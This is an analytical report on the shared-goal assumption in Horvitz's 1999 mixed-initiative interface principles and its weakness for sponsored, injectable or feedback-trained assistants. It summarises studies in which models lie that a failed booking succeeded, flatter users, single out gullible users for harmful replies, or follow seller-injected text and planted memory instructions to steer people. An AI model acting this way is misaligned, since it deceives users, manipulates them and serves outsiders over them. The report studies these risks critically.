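# Shared-goal assumptions in the 1999 principles of mixed-initiative user interfaces

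## The twelve principles, the LookOut assistant and the assumption they share

A mixed-initiative interface lets either the user or the system start an action or a dialog. An email program that notices a proposed meeting and offers to enter it in the calendar is mixed-initiative, unlike a word processor that only waits for commands. The best-known design rules for such software come from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a conference paper from Microsoft Research. The paper sets out twelve principles and describes LookOut, a prototype that read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule appointments.

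The principles concern a program that is unsure what its user wants. They cover how such a program should weigh a guess, when it should ask and how it should withdraw. They take for granted that the system chooses its actions by what is best for the user, which this report calls the shared-goal assumption. This was easy to assume about a calendar helper in 1999, but it is harder to assume about an assistant whose provider sells advertising, or which reads text that strangers wrote, or which acquired its objective in training. It therefore matters how much of Horvitz's advice depends on this assumption.

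### The quarrel over agents

In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction disagreed about whether software should act on its own initiative. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland thought it mostly should not, while Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought it would have to. They debated this at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

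Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software that people operate by acting on visible objects. The actions are quick, small and reversible, and the screen responds at once (he gave a figure of a tenth of a second). His first example, FilmFinder, showed some 1,500 films as coloured dots, which the user filtered with sliders for length or popularity. Another display plotted about 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. His group first took some odd lines of dots in it for a bug, but they turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns, which people see instantly.

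His deeper concern was responsibility. He thought that users who can see and predict what the software does will take responsibility for the result, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this by making the computer look responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator caused.

Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that knows a particular user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people needed agents because they were overloaded. Computers now gave access to a vast network that nobody had organized, the typical user was no longer a professional, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. People with too much to handle delegate, she argued, as a professor delegates to students. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a person tell an agent to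 sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at twelve dollars, accepting no less than nine, and lowering the price only near the end. The agent then haggled with other people or their agents. She answered the complaint that this meant giving up control by saying that she did give up some and didn't mind, just as she didn't mind leaving the details of a car repair to a mechanic.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than its title suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive algorithms might be useful "below the table", as long as the part the user sees stayed predictable.

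Neither Maes nor Shneiderman asked whose side the agent is on. Maes likened the software agent to a travel agent and a car mechanic. We hire both knowing that the travel agent may earn a commission and the mechanic may recommend an unnecessary repair, but in the debate they appear only as helpers who save us trouble. Kasbah did involve opposed interests, since the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, but each agent was assumed to be loyal to its owner. Shneiderman's complaint that agents get between users and their work was about obscurity, not divided loyalty. However, his remedies (visible state, predictable behavior, reversible steps) do not obviously require the software to be well disposed.

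Horvitz did not take a side in the agents debate. He warned against building elaborate reasoning systems to patch a badly designed interface, and against confining people to manual operation where automation could save real effort. He argued that engineers should design the interface and the automation together from the start. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays in Allen, Horvitz and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, likewise presented the field as a more productive way to frame the debate. She defined mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time.

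### LookOut at work

Suppose a colleague wrote yesterday to propose lunch "tomorrow", and the user opens the message today. LookOut processes the header, subject and body. A text classifier trained on earlier mail estimates the probability that this user will want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability of goal G given evidence E. LookOut compares it with thresholds that reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting. If the probability is low, LookOut waits, and the user carries on with Outlook by hand or clicks LookOut's icon to call it up. If the probability is in a middle range, LookOut asks whether the user would like help, and if it is high, LookOut goes ahead.

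If LookOut goes ahead, it analyzes the message again. It interprets dates relative to when the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday means today. It also has patterns for vaguer phrases, such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch". It then opens the calendar, fills in the appointment fields as best it can, and shows the result for the user to edit and save. If the text doesn't give a definite day and hour, LookOut shows a wider view, such as the relevant week, and leaves the rest to the user. This saves the user a modest amount of work, since they would otherwise have to find the calendar button, search for the day, enter the times and type a subject. Even a wrong guess usually puts the user near the right spot in the calendar.

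LookOut could do this through ordinary windows and dialog boxes or through an animated character that spoke and listened. The character made the appointment if the user said "yes" or "do it", and nodded and disappeared if the user said "go away".

The harms discussed in the paper are small. The worst is an unwanted window or an ill-timed question, and the appointment stays a draft until the user saves it.

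### The principles

Horvitz drew up his list in answer to specific complaints about the agents of the day. They guessed badly about what users wanted, they took too little account of the costs of acting, they chose bad moments, and they gave users too few chances to steer them or to repair their results. Microsoft's Clippy, the animated office helper of 1996, became the standard example. As Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, recall, it offered help when the user needed none. In plain words the twelve principles are these:

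1. Automate where automation gives real value beyond what the user can get by direct manipulation.
2. Treat the user's goals as uncertain, and reason with that uncertainty.
3. Time services and alerts by the state of the user's attention.
4. Choose actions by their expected value, given the costs, the benefits and the uncertainty.
5. Ask the user when a key uncertainty remains, and count the bother of the question as a cost.
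6. Let the user start and stop the service directly and quickly.
7. Keep the cost of wrong guesses about action and timing low.
8. When the goal is unclear, do less but do it correctly.
9. Make it easy for the user to complete or refine the system's results.
10. Behave with the courtesy that people expect of a benevolent assistant.
11. Remember recent interactions, so that the user can refer back to them.
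12. Keep learning about the user's goals and needs by observation.

Many of the principles concern how the system should make good choices. Principle 6 instead lets the user start or stop the service, and Principle 9 lets the user change what it produced.

Designers have taken up the principles unevenly. Monadjemi and colleagues reviewed 36 data-analysis systems whose designers called them mixed-initiative, and coded which of the twelve principles each one followed. The most common were easy refinement of results, in 19 systems, and significant value from automation, in 16. These counts call for some caution, because the two coders who read each paper agreed least on this question before discussion, with an overlap of 0.45 between their sets of tags. But the general picture, in which most systems recommend something and the person then adjusts it, fits the low levels of automation that the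 same review found.

### Where the paper assumes a shared goal

The assumption comes to the surface in four places, and they do not carry equal weight.

The first is the statement of the problem. Horvitz describes a mixed-initiative approach as resting on the assumption that the software and the person using it can often "collaborate efficiently" on what that person wants to get done. The two parties work toward one set of goals, the user's, rather than bargaining over separate aims. The open questions are what those goals are and how the two parties should divide the work.

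The second place matters most because the decision rule depends on the assumption there. Horvitz takes the rule from decision theory: an agent should act on its own only when it believes that acting has a greater expected value than inaction "for the user". He assigns a utility to each of four outcomes, according to whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal. From these he derives how probable the goal must be for action to be worthwhile. He describes the system as deciding whether a service is in the user's best interest when it compares its estimate with that threshold. But the formula works with anyone's utilities, so the rule is benign only if the utilities are the user's. With an advertiser's utilities, it would return an equally definite threshold, above which acting is best for the advertiser.

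The other two passages are about manners. Principle 10 calls for courtesies that match what people expect of "a benevolent assistant". Horvitz writes that he wanted LookOut to handle silence and refusal with the sensibility of an "intuitive, courteous butler", who makes a useful suggestion now and then and gets out of the way when the user is busy. In both passages he assumes the assistant is benevolent and asks the designer only to make its conduct match, although a butler paid by someone else could behave the same way.

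In 1999, LookOut's design ensured that the program shared the user's goals, so it would be unfair to call the assumption an oversight. The designers supplied default utilities, and users could enter their own or directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting. LookOut updated its beliefs about the user but never learned what to value. It refined its estimate of which messages call for the calendar, and it could fit a model of how long the user likes to read before an offer of help. Its only objective came from the numbers a designer or user had entered, and the user could inspect the result of every action before saving it. Under those conditions, the remaining failures were failures of competence, which Horvitz set out to fix.

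The construction has one small gap. The designers chose the default utilities, and Microsoft also sold the calendar that LookOut opened. Nothing in the paper suggests that this influenced the defaults, but the designers could have set them to serve Microsoft's interests without changing the rest of the program. A user who never changed the settings would have had no reason to notice.

### What the successors kept

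The assumption of a shared goal predates the 1999 paper and continued after it. Monadjemi and colleagues trace it to Victor Riley, who in 1989 modeled mixed-initiative systems as machines and operators acting on the world to accomplish a shared goal. In all 36 systems they sampled, the human sets the goal, and they found no case in which the artificial agent set or explicitly altered it. When Horvitz looked back over the field in 2007, he used the model of people working together on a mutual goal, such as getting an oversized piece of furniture through a doorway, and the difficulties he listed concerned mutual understanding.

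Microsoft's researchers later condensed more than 150 design recommendations into one set of guidelines for AI products. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* presents the resulting paper partly as a twentieth-anniversary celebration of Horvitz's. Like Horvitz's principles, the guidelines on the poster, Microsoft (2019), call for making undesired services easy to dismiss, making mistakes easy to correct, and having the system ask or do less when it is uncertain about a user's goals. These items appear under the heading "When wrong" and address failures in which a system tries to help but makes a mistake. Two other guidelines, on social norms and unfair stereotypes, go beyond mistaken guesses, but they address offense and bias rather than a system pursuing a different goal.

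In the later paper *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, including Horvitz, discuss agents that use tools and so can spend money or overwrite files. They hold that the key to transparency and control is two-way communication that establishes common ground about the user's goals and how the agent means to reach them. They come close to questioning the shared-goal assumption when they remark that stating one's goals is not enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores them. Ignoring a goal the agent has understood is a different problem from misunderstanding it. But they set safety challenges outside the paper's scope and use the remark to argue for letting users verify what the agent does.

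*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help before anyone asks, gives the most explicit recent statement of the assumption in its definition of a proactive service intervention. The definition sets four conditions. The system must introduce something that its instructions did not already entail, such as an opportunity, a moment to act or a subgoal. It must have had an alternative, such as staying silent. It must choose based on beliefs about the user's objective, the environment and the consequences. And the objective must include "user-endorsed benefit or shared task benefit". A timer that the user has set fails the first condition because the user already chose when it would go off. The survey's reward function follows the fourth condition. It adds the benefit to the task and a long-term benefit that the user endorses, subtracts penalties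 for interruption, questioning, faulty execution and lost privacy, and has no term for the provider's revenue.

This definition makes the shared-goal assumption part of the term's meaning. If an assistant pushes a sponsor's product that does the user no good, it does not count as giving proactive service, even bad proactive service. That is a reasonable way to define a subject, but it does not help a person looking at a suggestion on the screen, who cannot tell whether the assistant behind it meets the fourth condition. The wording is also loose enough that an assistant that weighs the user's benefit together with advertising income would seem to pass, since the objective need only *include* the user's benefit. The survey does not rely on the objective alone, however. Tang and colleagues make permission a hard limit that no amount of expected utility can override.

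In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) similarly include the user in their definition of proactivity, which is anticipatory behavior that an agent undertakes, without an explicit request, to address gaps in the user's needs, opportunities or problems. In their study of 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single "misalignment", even when the work itself was correct. "Misalignment" here refers to intervention depth, meaning that the agent does more or less on its own than the user would like. This can happen even when the agent aims only to help the user.

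### Error, and three ways for the objective to differ

Clippy was a nuisance, but error is enough to explain why, without supposing that its objective differed from the user's. In the terms of Horvitz's model, p(G|E) was too high, and the program acted to serve a goal that the user did not have. A system with a divergent objective ranks some outcomes differently from the user, so system utility (the value by which the system actually chooses) departs from user utility (the value of the outcome to the user). These rankings include uncertain outcomes, so the objectives diverge even if both utilities count a needless interruption as bad but differ on how bad, because they will sometimes favor different choices about whether to risk one.

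One can distinguish error from a divergent objective by imagining that the system learns for certain what the user wants. If the bad behavior then stops, it came from error, but if it continues or grows more skillful, the system's objective diverges from the user's. The distinction matters in practice because nearly all of Horvitz's remedies for error give the system better information about the user, and that information would also help a system that, like a salesman, has its own objective. By this test, a designer who mistakenly sets the cost of interruption too low also creates a divergence, though an unintended one. In LookOut this divergence was mild because the user could reset the number.

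An assistant's objective may diverge from the user's because of its provider. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising space, gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favors a product less suited to the user. The platform is choosing how much of the assistant's ability to use for the user's benefit, so this is not a technical fault. The law does not automatically prevent it either. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a conversational assistant owes its user no fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that binds a trustee, for example) and could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge.

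*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests on twelve language models in which a counter-prompt of about thirty tokens, typed by the user, removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in every model. This encouraging result suggests that this sort of preference for sponsors is not deeply embedded in a system. Still, the remedy works only for people who suspect a sponsor and know what to type, and the paper identifies harmful sponsored products as the exception that should concern policymakers.

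An outsider is another possible source. In *Agents of Alienation*, an essay written when Microsoft's "Bob" was the prominent agent, Jaron Lanier predicted that once people see the world through agents, advertising will become the art of controlling the agents, "through bribing, hacking, whatever". He expected an arms race between armored agents and advertising agencies. Oddly, he treated this as one of the merely practical problems, to be dealt with before his main charge that people make themselves stupider to make agents look smart.

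LookOut was already open to outside influence, because its evidence was the text of an email written by someone other than the user. A sender who wanted a meeting could, in principle, have worded a message to bring up the calendar. The sender could only have caused an error this way, since the message could influence LookOut's estimate but not its utilities. An assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language is more exposed, because text it reads as information may also act as an instruction, in which case the outsider has changed what the system is trying to do.

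Training, the remaining source, can produce a divergence that nobody intended. Developers might reward an assistant whenever the user accepts a suggestion, because acceptance is easy to record and most of the time goes with being helpful. But in their survey, Tang and colleagues point out that the system records a refusal after a poor suggestion, whereas when it stays silent it gets no evidence of whether help would have been welcome. Rewarding acceptance therefore favors the moments when people readily say yes, and may neglect people who needed help more. A high acceptance rate can also come from persuasive defaults. For these reasons, Tang and colleagues treat trust, engagement and acceptance as observations that need interpreting, and warn against maximizing them automatically. An assistant trained to maximize acceptance has a different objective from the user's when the user will agree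 to something that does no good, which is also when the user is least likely to notice the difference.

LookOut also learned from what its user did, but it used what it learned to update the probability, which is a belief, and never the utilities.

### The survival test

This report applies one test to all twelve principles. A principle passes if it still protects or benefits the user when the system's utility differs from the user's.

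The test changes one thing about the interface Horvitz describes: the system makes its choices according to its own utility, while the user still chooses according to theirs. The result is judged by user utility alone and compared with the same system without the principle, rather than with a loyal assistant, which would be better. A principle can therefore survive the test even if the user ends up much worse off than with LookOut.

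A restaurant chain, for example, could pay for a version of LookOut that proposes one of its branches whenever a message mentions lunch. The classifier, the memory of recent exchanges and the polite withdrawal could all stay the same, and the user might get a useful appointment most days. The test is to ask which of the twelve principles would help the user on the other days, when they would rather eat somewhere else.

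Whether a principle still protects the user when the system has a different goal often depends on who carries it out. Some protections rely on the system restraining itself, which it may have reason to stop doing if its goal differs from the user's. Others are limits or stops enforced from outside the system, so they work whatever its goal is. Horvitz had no reason to separate the two, since a program that shares the user's goal will stop when asked as reliably as the operating system would stop it. Without a shared goal, two interfaces that look identical, down to the stop button, can differ in whether they protect the user.

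## Inferring, remembering and learning what the user wants

Principles 2, 11 and 12 concern how the system handles uncertainty about its user's goals, what it remembers about the user and how it keeps learning about them. LookOut combines most of this information into a single number, the goal probability p(G|E).

### From a message to a probability

Horvitz used text classification to predict whether a message would lead the user to open the calendar. Classifiers usually sort documents by subject, but LookOut's sorted messages by what the reader would want to do next. For example, a note about last week's lunch and a note proposing one next week should be in different classes, even though they share most of their words.

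The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which turns a message into a list of features, such as the words and phrases it contains, and gives each feature a weight. "Thursday" might have a positive weight and "unsubscribe" a negative one. The message's score is based on the sum of its features' weights. Training sets the weights to define the boundary that separates the relevant examples from the irrelevant ones with the widest margin. LookOut's designers added features made for the scheduling task and trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a new message, the classifier returned the likelihood that this user would want the calendar.

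The even split of the training messages matters because real mail is rarely half about appointments. Suppose that only one message in ten calls for the calendar. If the classifier assumes that half of all messages are relevant, a rating of 0.9 means the message's features are nine times as common among relevant messages as among irrelevant ones. But the odds before reading the message were one to nine, so the correct probability is 0.5. Horvitz describes no correction for this mismatch, which is one reason a system trained in a laboratory would need to keep learning from its owner's mail.

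Lumiere, a Microsoft Research project that Horvitz and four colleagues had described in 1998, was related to LookOut but more ambitious. It used Bayesian models to infer the goals and needs of people using software. Horvitz describes this line of work as keeping running probabilities for several possible goals, based on the state of the program, the user's sequence of actions and the words of any query. Some of it used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link variables (a goal, say, and the actions it tends to produce) by conditional probabilities. For example, suppose a program estimates a 20 percent chance that the user wants to draw a chart. If the user then does something four times as common among people with that goal as among everyone else, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a 50 percent chance.

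LookOut was narrower. It considered one goal and one message at a time, and its evidence was mostly what someone other than the user had written. Both projects produced a probability about the user's goals. The utilities separately determine what the system should do with that probability.

### Accurate for whom?

Better estimates helped LookOut's users because the utilities were the users' own. The classifier contains no utilities, so the restaurant chain from the earlier example could use it unchanged.

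In decision theory, free information can't lower the expected utility of the party who decides with it, but it can harm other people affected by the decision. Suppose a restaurant chain controls what an assistant suggests to 100 users who receive mail about lunch. Twenty would accept any restaurant the assistant suggested, including one they would regret, and the other 80 would only be annoyed. The chain gains one unit for each acceptance and loses half a unit for each annoyed user. If it can't tell the two groups apart, suggesting its branch to everyone would gain it 20 units and lose it 40, so it makes no suggestion. An accurate classifier lets it make the suggestion to only the 20, and the better inference harms them without helping any users.

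If each annoyed user costs the chain only a tenth of a unit, the system that can't infer what each user wants bothers everyone, because 20 minus 8 is still a profit, while the accurate one leaves 80 people alone. So the same gain in accuracy can hurt users or spare them, depending on a cost that the sponsor knows and they don't. Accurate inference is neutral in the sense that it identifies what the user wants without giving the system a reason to provide it.

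### When the assistant supplies the reasons

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside seller could exploit the information an assistant holds. The seller offered one of the options a user was choosing between. (They call the seller a "provider", but it is not the company that runs the assistant.) It could write only the content attached to its own product. It could not see the user's data, alter the recorded facts about any option, or change the assistant's instructions and permissions.

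A seller in this position knows its product but not the customer. The injected text got around this by instructing the assistant to keep the seller's option in focus, connect what it knew about the user with what the option actually offered, and propose specific follow-up help, such as a setup checklist. The text contained no personal information and could be reused for any user. The assistant itself looked up the user's requirements, as it was entitled to do, and wrote the personalized case for the product.

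The tests used invented choices in shopping, travel, software and research, and office life. Each condition had 144 task blocks, made from 24 task families with two user profiles and three difficulty levels each. Every block offered three options. Depending on the difficulty, the seller's option was stronger than its rivals, roughly competitive, or weaker in quality and cost, but it always met the user's core requirements. GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three existing environments for proactive agents. PARE lets the assistant read the user's local notes, TGL first determines whether to activate the assistant, and ProPerSim retrieves material from a memory of the user. Six language models played the user, three of them American (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) and three Chinese (GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Each block ran once with neutral seller content and once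 with the full injected directions, with everything else held equal.

The main measure was how often the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's option. It rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. These are the averages over the six users:

| Environment | Option chosen, neutral content | Option chosen, injected content | Gain in points | Assistant correctly tied user's context to the option |
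|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 | 0.2% → 99.8% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 | 0.0% → 68.2% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 | 36.0% → 73.5% |

Wang and colleagues tested the directions in different combinations to find out which ones affected the choice of option, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user. In PARE, telling the assistant only to keep the option in focus led to that option being chosen in 43.8 percent of blocks. Adding the direction to use personal context raised this to 79.9 percent. The corresponding gains were 16.7 points in TGL and 4.9 in ProPerSim. Offers of follow-up help did not raise the rate in any environment without the personal reasons, but did raise it further when combined with them.

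To separate the effect of personal fit from that of length, the researchers took proposals from 43 of the competitive PARE blocks and showed them to simulated users again. Proposals written without the instruction to use personal context averaged 446 words and were accepted 55.8 percent of the time. Expanding them to 970 words raised acceptance only to 60.5 percent. The personally matched proposals were shorter, at 338 words, and were accepted 90.7 percent of the time. Proposals that described the wrong configuration for the user failed every time, regardless of length. The seller therefore gained most when the assistant understood the user correctly.

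The effect also appeared in conversation. In 25 further tasks, such as getting a user to join an event or take on an unpaid duty, the user could object over up to five exchanges. With GPT-5 in both roles, the share of conversations in which the assistant materially supported the outsider's goal rose from 32 to 92 percent. The share in which the user fully approved rose from 8 to 24 percent, or from two tasks to six.

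All the users were simulated, so the percentages describe how language models respond to a sales pitch. Other evidence is needed to show whether real shoppers respond similarly. Wang and colleagues studied what happens once such text has influenced the assistant, and did not try to measure how often it would get past an assistant's defenses.

Some of the largest gain, 77 points in PARE, may reflect the difference between a poorly argued recommendation and a well argued one, because the assistant with neutral content almost never used the user's notes to argue for the target option. With GPT-5 as the user, nearly two-thirds of the neutral PARE blocks ended with no option chosen, against about a tenth under the full directions. The ProPerSim gain of 33.7 points is probably a better guide to an assistant that already personalizes its advice, although the environments differ in other ways too.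 The seller's option was the best one in a third of the tasks, so choosing it was not always a mistake. The worrying cases are those in which it was weaker than its rivals. Users chose it less often in those cases, but they still chose it some of the time in every combination Wang and colleagues broke down by difficulty.

### Learning from what the user does

LookOut continued to collect examples after it was installed. If the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a set time of reading a message, LookOut saved that message as relevant. Users could schedule when the program would use the saved messages to refine its model. This method takes little extra effort, because people label their own mail by working as usual.

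Interpreting calendar use as a sign of what the user wants assumes that the user opened the calendar because they wanted it. That is a fair assumption while LookOut makes no offers, but once it starts making them, some of the openings result from the offers.

Suppose LookOut prompts the user about 100 messages, of which 30 truly need scheduling. The user opens the calendar for those 30, and the prompt also leads them to open it for 14 of the other 70, out of curiosity or because agreeing was the quickest way to clear the screen. If LookOut counts all these openings, it records 44 messages as relevant, nearly a third of them wrongly. Its estimated goal probability for messages of this kind rises from 30 to 44 percent. With an action threshold of 40 percent, LookOut would now act where it should have waited. If it then opened the calendar by itself and counted that too, it would record all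 100 messages as relevant, using its own actions as evidence of the user's goal.

Horvitz does not say whether the classifier's log excluded openings that followed a prompt. He says that, for the separate timing model, LookOut stored cases in which people used it in a "user-directed manner", so the designers were aware of the difference between prompted and unprompted use.

In this example, LookOut could correct the record better by staying silent on a random sample of messages than by discarding every prompted opening, which would also remove the 30 genuine cases. If it stays silent on 20 of the 100 messages, the user should open the calendar unprompted for about six of them, which recovers the true rate of 30 percent. The drawback is that the user has to start those six appointments by hand.

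This kind of contamination would be an honest error in LookOut, and a designer who noticed it would want to fix it. A company that earns money from each opening has less reason to look for it. To the restaurant chain, the 14 extra openings are extra customers, and a silent sample would cost it sales to prove that those customers had not wanted to come.

### Feedback that the system can influence

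A contaminated record gave LookOut a wrong belief but did not change its utilities. Many later systems learn their goals from people's reactions, which makes influence over those reactions more serious.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalized the problem. The usual model of such a system is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can be altered by the system's actions.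 The same event can then score well under one θ and badly under another.

In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates the same material at +100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two, and +100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, although he would have objected at the outset.

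The example is contrived, but the incentive is more general. Carroll and colleagues consider a class of cases in which a person's preferences can change once and permanently. They prove that influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon whenever the changed person yields a higher average reward than the system could get without the change. Planning less far ahead does not reliably remove the incentive, since clickbait raises reward immediately. A system that held on to the person's original preferences would work to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one.

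Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The strictest condition they consider requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

This complicates the shared-goal assumption even when no sponsor is involved. A system designed to satisfy the user might do so by making the user easier to satisfy. What is best for the user then depends on whether one asks the user before or after that change.

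Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for such behavior in actual language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the approval and disapproval of simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted support for a harmful habit and approved when they got it, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, unseen by the user. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

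Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users in the therapy setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful replies, but treated the others properly. It could do this without being told that the users were gullible. The case resembles that of the restaurant chain's 20 easy customers, except that nobody had programmed the model to look for such users. It was trained only to win approval, and reading each user more accurately helped it win more.

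Two remedies did less than the researchers had hoped. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model replaced lying with subtler attempts to steer the user away from booking. Here too the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had chosen settings where they expected trouble. The experiments show that the incentive is strong enough for a simple training method to produce this behavior, but they don't measure how often it would occur in a commercial system.

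In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It also found that memory of the user made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because the users in its trial liked it.

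*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training a chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give its replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, so the researchers first built a model to predict which replies would. They then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of that prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the lighter weight on Love raised Love reactions by 9.7 percent and the heavier one by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on Love rose.

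Too much of this training produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart reaction to end a conversation warmly, so the model had learned to create the kind of moment when they press it. The calendar example has the same fault. The developers wanted to know whether a reply had pleased the user, but they recorded heart reactions, which the system could prompt in other ways.

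That failure was easy to spot because it was silly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on 15 successive versions of a chat model for social characters, describes one that was harder to spot. Its developers say their primary focus was "engagement rather than utility". For the twelfth version, the model that predicted users' preferences favored the new replies 70.7 percent of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in the live test, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9 percent. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect predictor, and afterwards they kept that rate below 65 percent. The fix was sensible, but they caught the problem because engagement had dropped, and the same check would have passed a version that raised engagement at the user's expense.

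Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence that people sometimes approve of what may be bad for them. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. Training a system on the ratings alone would therefore push it slightly toward such behavior. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than the harm itself, and they acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer.

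Personalization makes the problem harder to detect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each individual wants, but concedes that the same knowledge would show a system which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person. It warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's wishes in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appears to be serving those wishes. After such a shift, the system's record of what the user wants would be accurate, so a check of its inferences would find nothing wrong.

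*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences. It would compare the preferences the person is expected to have under the system with those expected under a baseline policy, and cap the size of each shift and the total over time. This addresses the problem better than more accurate inference does. But the baseline is hard to set because no one can observe what a person would have come to want without the system. Whoever chooses the baseline and measures the distance from it also decides what counts as no influence, so a provider with a stake in the answer would be a poor choice.

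### What the assistant remembers, and who can change it

Under Principle 11, the system needs only enough memory of recent exchanges for the user to mention "that meeting" without describing it again. Horvitz puts "shared" in quotation marks when he describes these short-term experiences. The assistant doesn't need much loyalty to the user to be useful in this way, since even a sponsored assistant saves the user some typing if it knows which meeting they mean.

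Present-day assistants remember far more. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that listens to a stream of information and decides at each step whether to stay silent, help at once, or consult its memory first. It keeps one store for the current session, one for stable traits of the user, and one for long-term history. In effect, it combines Principles 2, 11 and 12 in a single loop. Its stated objective is to maximize the value of help in meeting the user's hidden needs, minus a penalty for intrusion. Like Horvitz, Xie and colleagues write the shared goal into the formula, and the three stores would work equally well with a different goal.

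Users make few of the decisions about what goes into such stores. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved from 80 people who donated their data. Only 4 percent of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something. About half contained psychological information, such as a person's fears or aims, and 84 percent were directly grounded in what the user had said.

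Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where ChatGPT had saved over 95 percent of entries without being asked. They also found that it sometimes recorded a passing mention of symptoms as a lasting diagnosis. Both studies identified requests by words such as "remember", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but probably too few to change the findings. OpenAI has since announced a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that compiles information about a person from many conversations.

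Outside companies have tried to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers, reviewing links in email over 60 days, found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Most were attached to a helpful-looking "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All were real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and one was a security company. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

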